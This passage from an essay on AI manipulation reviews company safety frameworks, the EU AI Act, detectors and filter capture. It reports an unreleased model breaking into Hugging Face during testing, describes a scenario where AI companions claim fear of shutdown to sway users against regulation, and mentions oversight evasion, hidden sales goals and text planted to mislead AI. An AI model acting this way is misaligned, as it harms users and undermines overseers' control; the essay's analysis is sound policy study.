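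This preference is reasonable because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, and testing the model alone can't show whether someone has them. But OpenAI can monitor only the people who use its services, so it would not see a propagandist using a downloaded model. Even on those services, it might not recognise a system prompt with a subtle sales goal among millions of ordinary ones.

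OpenAI began revising its safety rules again in August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and a second model, Astra, approached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring during its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs. Without a threshold for manipulation, no test result would oblige OpenAI to spend anything comparable on guarding against it. OpenAI was still applying the existing cyber threshold on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met that threshold.

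#### Google DeepMind

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its own. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to prepare a safety case (a structured argument that its safeguards are sufficient) and have an internal body approve it.

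In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google representative described the company's response to the danger, beginning with tracking the capability and developing new tests. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind those tests.

Google kept the level in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, but it too calls the level exploratory. The framework leaves several gaps:

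- Version 3.1 added lower warning levels for weapons and for misalignment, which cover significant harms short of severe ones. It added none for manipulation.
- The manipulation level covers only people who misuse a model. For misaligned AI, Google tests whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight, which it could do without being especially persuasive.
- For misuse risks, Google requires proof that the safeguards work before outsiders use the model, but not before its own staff do. Staff would probably be the first people a misaligned AI tried to persuade.

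Google recommends the same level of security against theft for highly manipulative models as for models that could help with cyberattacks. It decided against costlier protection partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Those defences presumably include detectors, education and honest news sources, so Google's decision relies partly on defences that others have yet to build.

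The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February. The policy focuses on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises, which do not include persuasion. Anthropic addresses further legal requirements in separate documents. It can therefore assess manipulation for European regulators without setting a threshold for it in its main policy.

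#### How one release can weaken other companies' limits

Google and OpenAI both take competitors into account in their safety decisions. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the situation has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

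The reasoning is sound for each company alone, because restricting a highly manipulative model prevents little harm if anyone can already download a similar one. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful one influences the standard for the others. Google acknowledges the underlying problem when it says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

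#### Rules for how models behave

Safety frameworks mostly address a model's capabilities, while rules of conduct govern how it should behave. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, forbid a model to steer users towards its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or by emphasising some facts and concealing others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it discusses, but may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests.

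These rules come closer to covering ordinary manipulation than the capability thresholds do. They apply to small harms as well as catastrophes, and they address paltering, which a simple truth constraint allows. A model that followed them would probably have refused to covertly promote basic income to the woman with the budget.

Getting models to follow the rules is difficult. A developer can train and test for obvious violations such as false urgency, but selective emphasis is much harder to recognise, even for human judges. The rules also apply only to models whose developers adopt them, and only until someone retrains the model.

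### European law

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal ban on AI manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers people who use a system as well as those who sell it, and the Act's open-source exemption does not apply.

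The ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The main criticism is that these conditions are hard to prove. In Akbulut and colleagues' results on investments, 65% of people who had leaned against an investment switched to it when the AI had instructions to manipulate them, compared with 62% when it had only a hidden goal. If the manipulative techniques put nobody off, then about three of every 65 people who switched did so because of the techniques, and the other 62 would have switched anyway. Nothing in a transcript would identify the three. For health supplements the share was larger, at about 14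 of every 55, but a particular buyer still could not show that the techniques had probably changed their decision.

Regulators are in a stronger position than individual buyers. The Act also refers to harm to groups of people, so a regulator could rely on a randomised experiment like this one. The regulator would need access to the system and the money to recruit thousands of participants. The company's own instructions could be simpler evidence of an aim to manipulate, if the regulator could obtain them.

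Even then, the harm has to be significant. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. If a chatbot persuaded a million people to spend €5 each on a useless supplement, they would lose €5 million in total, but no buyer would lose much. Political manipulation is even harder to fit under the ban. The woman with the budget became more supportive of basic income, and it is difficult to say what significant harm she or anyone else suffered.

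The requirement protects ordinary advertising and charity appeals, which might otherwise break the law whenever they used emotion. But it means the ban works best against frauds and dangerous products, many of which are already illegal.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Developers who sign it must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the three other risks in OpenAI's legal framework. This gives developers a reason to examine manipulation even when their own policies omit it.

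OpenAI's response suggests that a developer can acknowledge the risk without accepting a measurable limit. Regulators could ask for more, and the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Meta, which had released the downloadable Llama models, declined to sign the code when it came out. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

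None of this would do much to stop a propagandist outside Europe who uses a downloaded model under a false name. The ban may legally apply if the messages reach Europeans, but a regulator would have to find the person before enforcing it.

### Getting detectors to the people who need them

A detector can protect people from manipulators whom no developer or regulator can reach, but only if those people install it. Ad blockers are a rough guide to how many would. By one informal estimate, about 30% of internet users have one, and adoption on phones is about half that. Ad blockers have been available for decades, and users see the benefit immediately. A manipulation detector adds clutter and sometimes flags things its user agrees with, so 30% would be an impressive result.

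Warning software would lose most of its overall benefit if only 30% of people installed it. In the Watchdog experiment, warnings cut the rate at which people followed a manipulative chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. At 30% adoption, the overall rate would fall only to 66.3%, assuming everyone was equally susceptible. The people who installed the software would probably also be more wary than average, which would reduce the benefit further. By contrast, a developer who changes a chatbot changes it for all its users at once.

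Browser extensions also depend on browser companies, which decide what an extension may read or change. Extension developers complain that Chrome has already made ad blocking harder. Developers have repeatedly built tools that let readers attach notes to any web page, but few people have used them. Readers who install one find hardly any notes, so they have little reason to keep it or to write any.

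Language models could help by writing the first notes before there are many human contributors. Another suggestion is to start with a small community and a limited set of pages, such as the 20 most popular posts on a technology news site each day, so that members would see each other's corrections often enough to find the tool useful. This approach suits articles that many people read, but not private conversations with a chatbot, where nobody else is present to add a correction.

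Someone would also have to pay for detection. Checking an hour's reading thoroughly could cost a dollar or much more, and few people would pay that every day. A bank that refunds victims of fraud might pay for its customers' detectors, since preventing fraud would save it money. A newspaper might do the same for its readers. A detector funded by advertising would be cheaper for users, but its makers would have a reason to overlook the techniques their advertisers use.

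#### Detectors inside AI assistants

One way to avoid the installation problem is to put the detector inside an assistant that people already use. Anyone can write an add-on for Claude, for example, and an official listing from Anthropic would bring it to more people. The assistant could then check an article, an email or another company's chatbot, either on request or automatically.

One technical objection is that web pages can contain text written to mislead an AI, and an assistant that reads thousands of pages will encounter some of it. Conventional software would therefore have to limit what the assistant can do, and run whatever checks it can without relying on the model's judgement.

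The other objection is that an assistant may not be independent of the manipulation it is meant to detect. A detector inside an assistant could protect people well against a propagandist's posts, because the assistant's maker has no stake in them. But people could not rely on it to expose the assistant's own flattery, or its promotion of a product that the maker was paid to advertise. Users could ask a rival company's assistant to check the conversation, but they would have to share it with a second company. Unless the check ran automatically, they would also have to suspect manipulation first.

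### Who controls the filter

A filter that most people trusted would be a powerful means of persuasion. After Barnes's point of no return, the owners of very persuasive systems could use such filters for their own purposes. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies fight proposed regulation through their AI companions, which tell users they fear being modified or shut down. The companions could as easily tell users that an independent filter was biased and recommend another.

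Governments might gain control with public support. Barnes imagines Western governments requiring assistants to tell people which sources are trustworthy, and citizens who fear disinformation welcoming technology that keeps beliefs from changing. Barnes's example from before chatbots became common is Facebook, whose efforts against misinformation led it to remove posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A commenter on the essay adds that one censor with AI could soon do work that once took hundreds, making it cheaper to hide opposing views as well as to promote official ones.

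A captured filter could mislead users even if all its flags were correct, which would be a form of paltering (misleading people with true statements). Suppose two parties each publish 100 misleading statements, and the filter flags 90 of the first party's and 30 of the second's. A user who checks the flags will find no mistakes, but will probably conclude that the first party misleads people three times as often. The filter's high precision would make this false impression more convincing.

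The law places some limits on governments that want to use filters this way. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views on the government's behalf. That ruling would restrain officials who pressed a filter company to flag their critics. It might not stop a government from publishing its own filter, because governments are generally free to express opinions.

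The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict expression only under laws clear enough for people to foresee their consequences. A general power to remove manipulative content might fail that test. In Google DeepMind's study, experts agreed with the company's detector on borderline messages only slightly more often than chance, so a writer could hardly predict what officials would decide.

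#### Open methods and competing filters

Publishing a filter's instructions, labelled examples and test results would make capture easier to detect. Outsiders could test for political bias by swapping the parties' names in several hundred passages and checking whether the filter flagged both versions at the same rate. This test would expose the filter in the example above, provided that they tested the version people used. Publishing these details would also help manipulators evade the filter, so there is a case for showing some of them only to several independent auditors.

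Competition would limit the power of any one filter, because users who suspected bias could switch and journalists could report cases where filters disagreed. But people might choose filters that criticised only their opponents. In Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, people need protective filters to stay sane, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from one another. Competition between filters that each served one group could worsen this isolation.

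A partial remedy is to give priority to notes that people with opposing views find helpful, so that a filter company could not decide alone which criticisms appear. This would work for widely read articles, though it might leave out accurate criticisms that one side refused to accept. For AI systems, Barnes suggests that certified models could answer disputed questions by reporting what different groups believe instead of giving their own answer. Barnes also suggests that developers could begin by guaranteeing truthfulness only in narrow situations.

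Barnes also recommends writing a careful guide for the people who judge truthfulness when developers train their models. Developers might adopt a good guide to save work, much as the AI company AI21 copied OpenAI's terms of use. That would quickly spread good standards, but also any mistakes in the guide. Filters from companies that relied on the same guide would tend to make the same errors, and users who compared them would mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.
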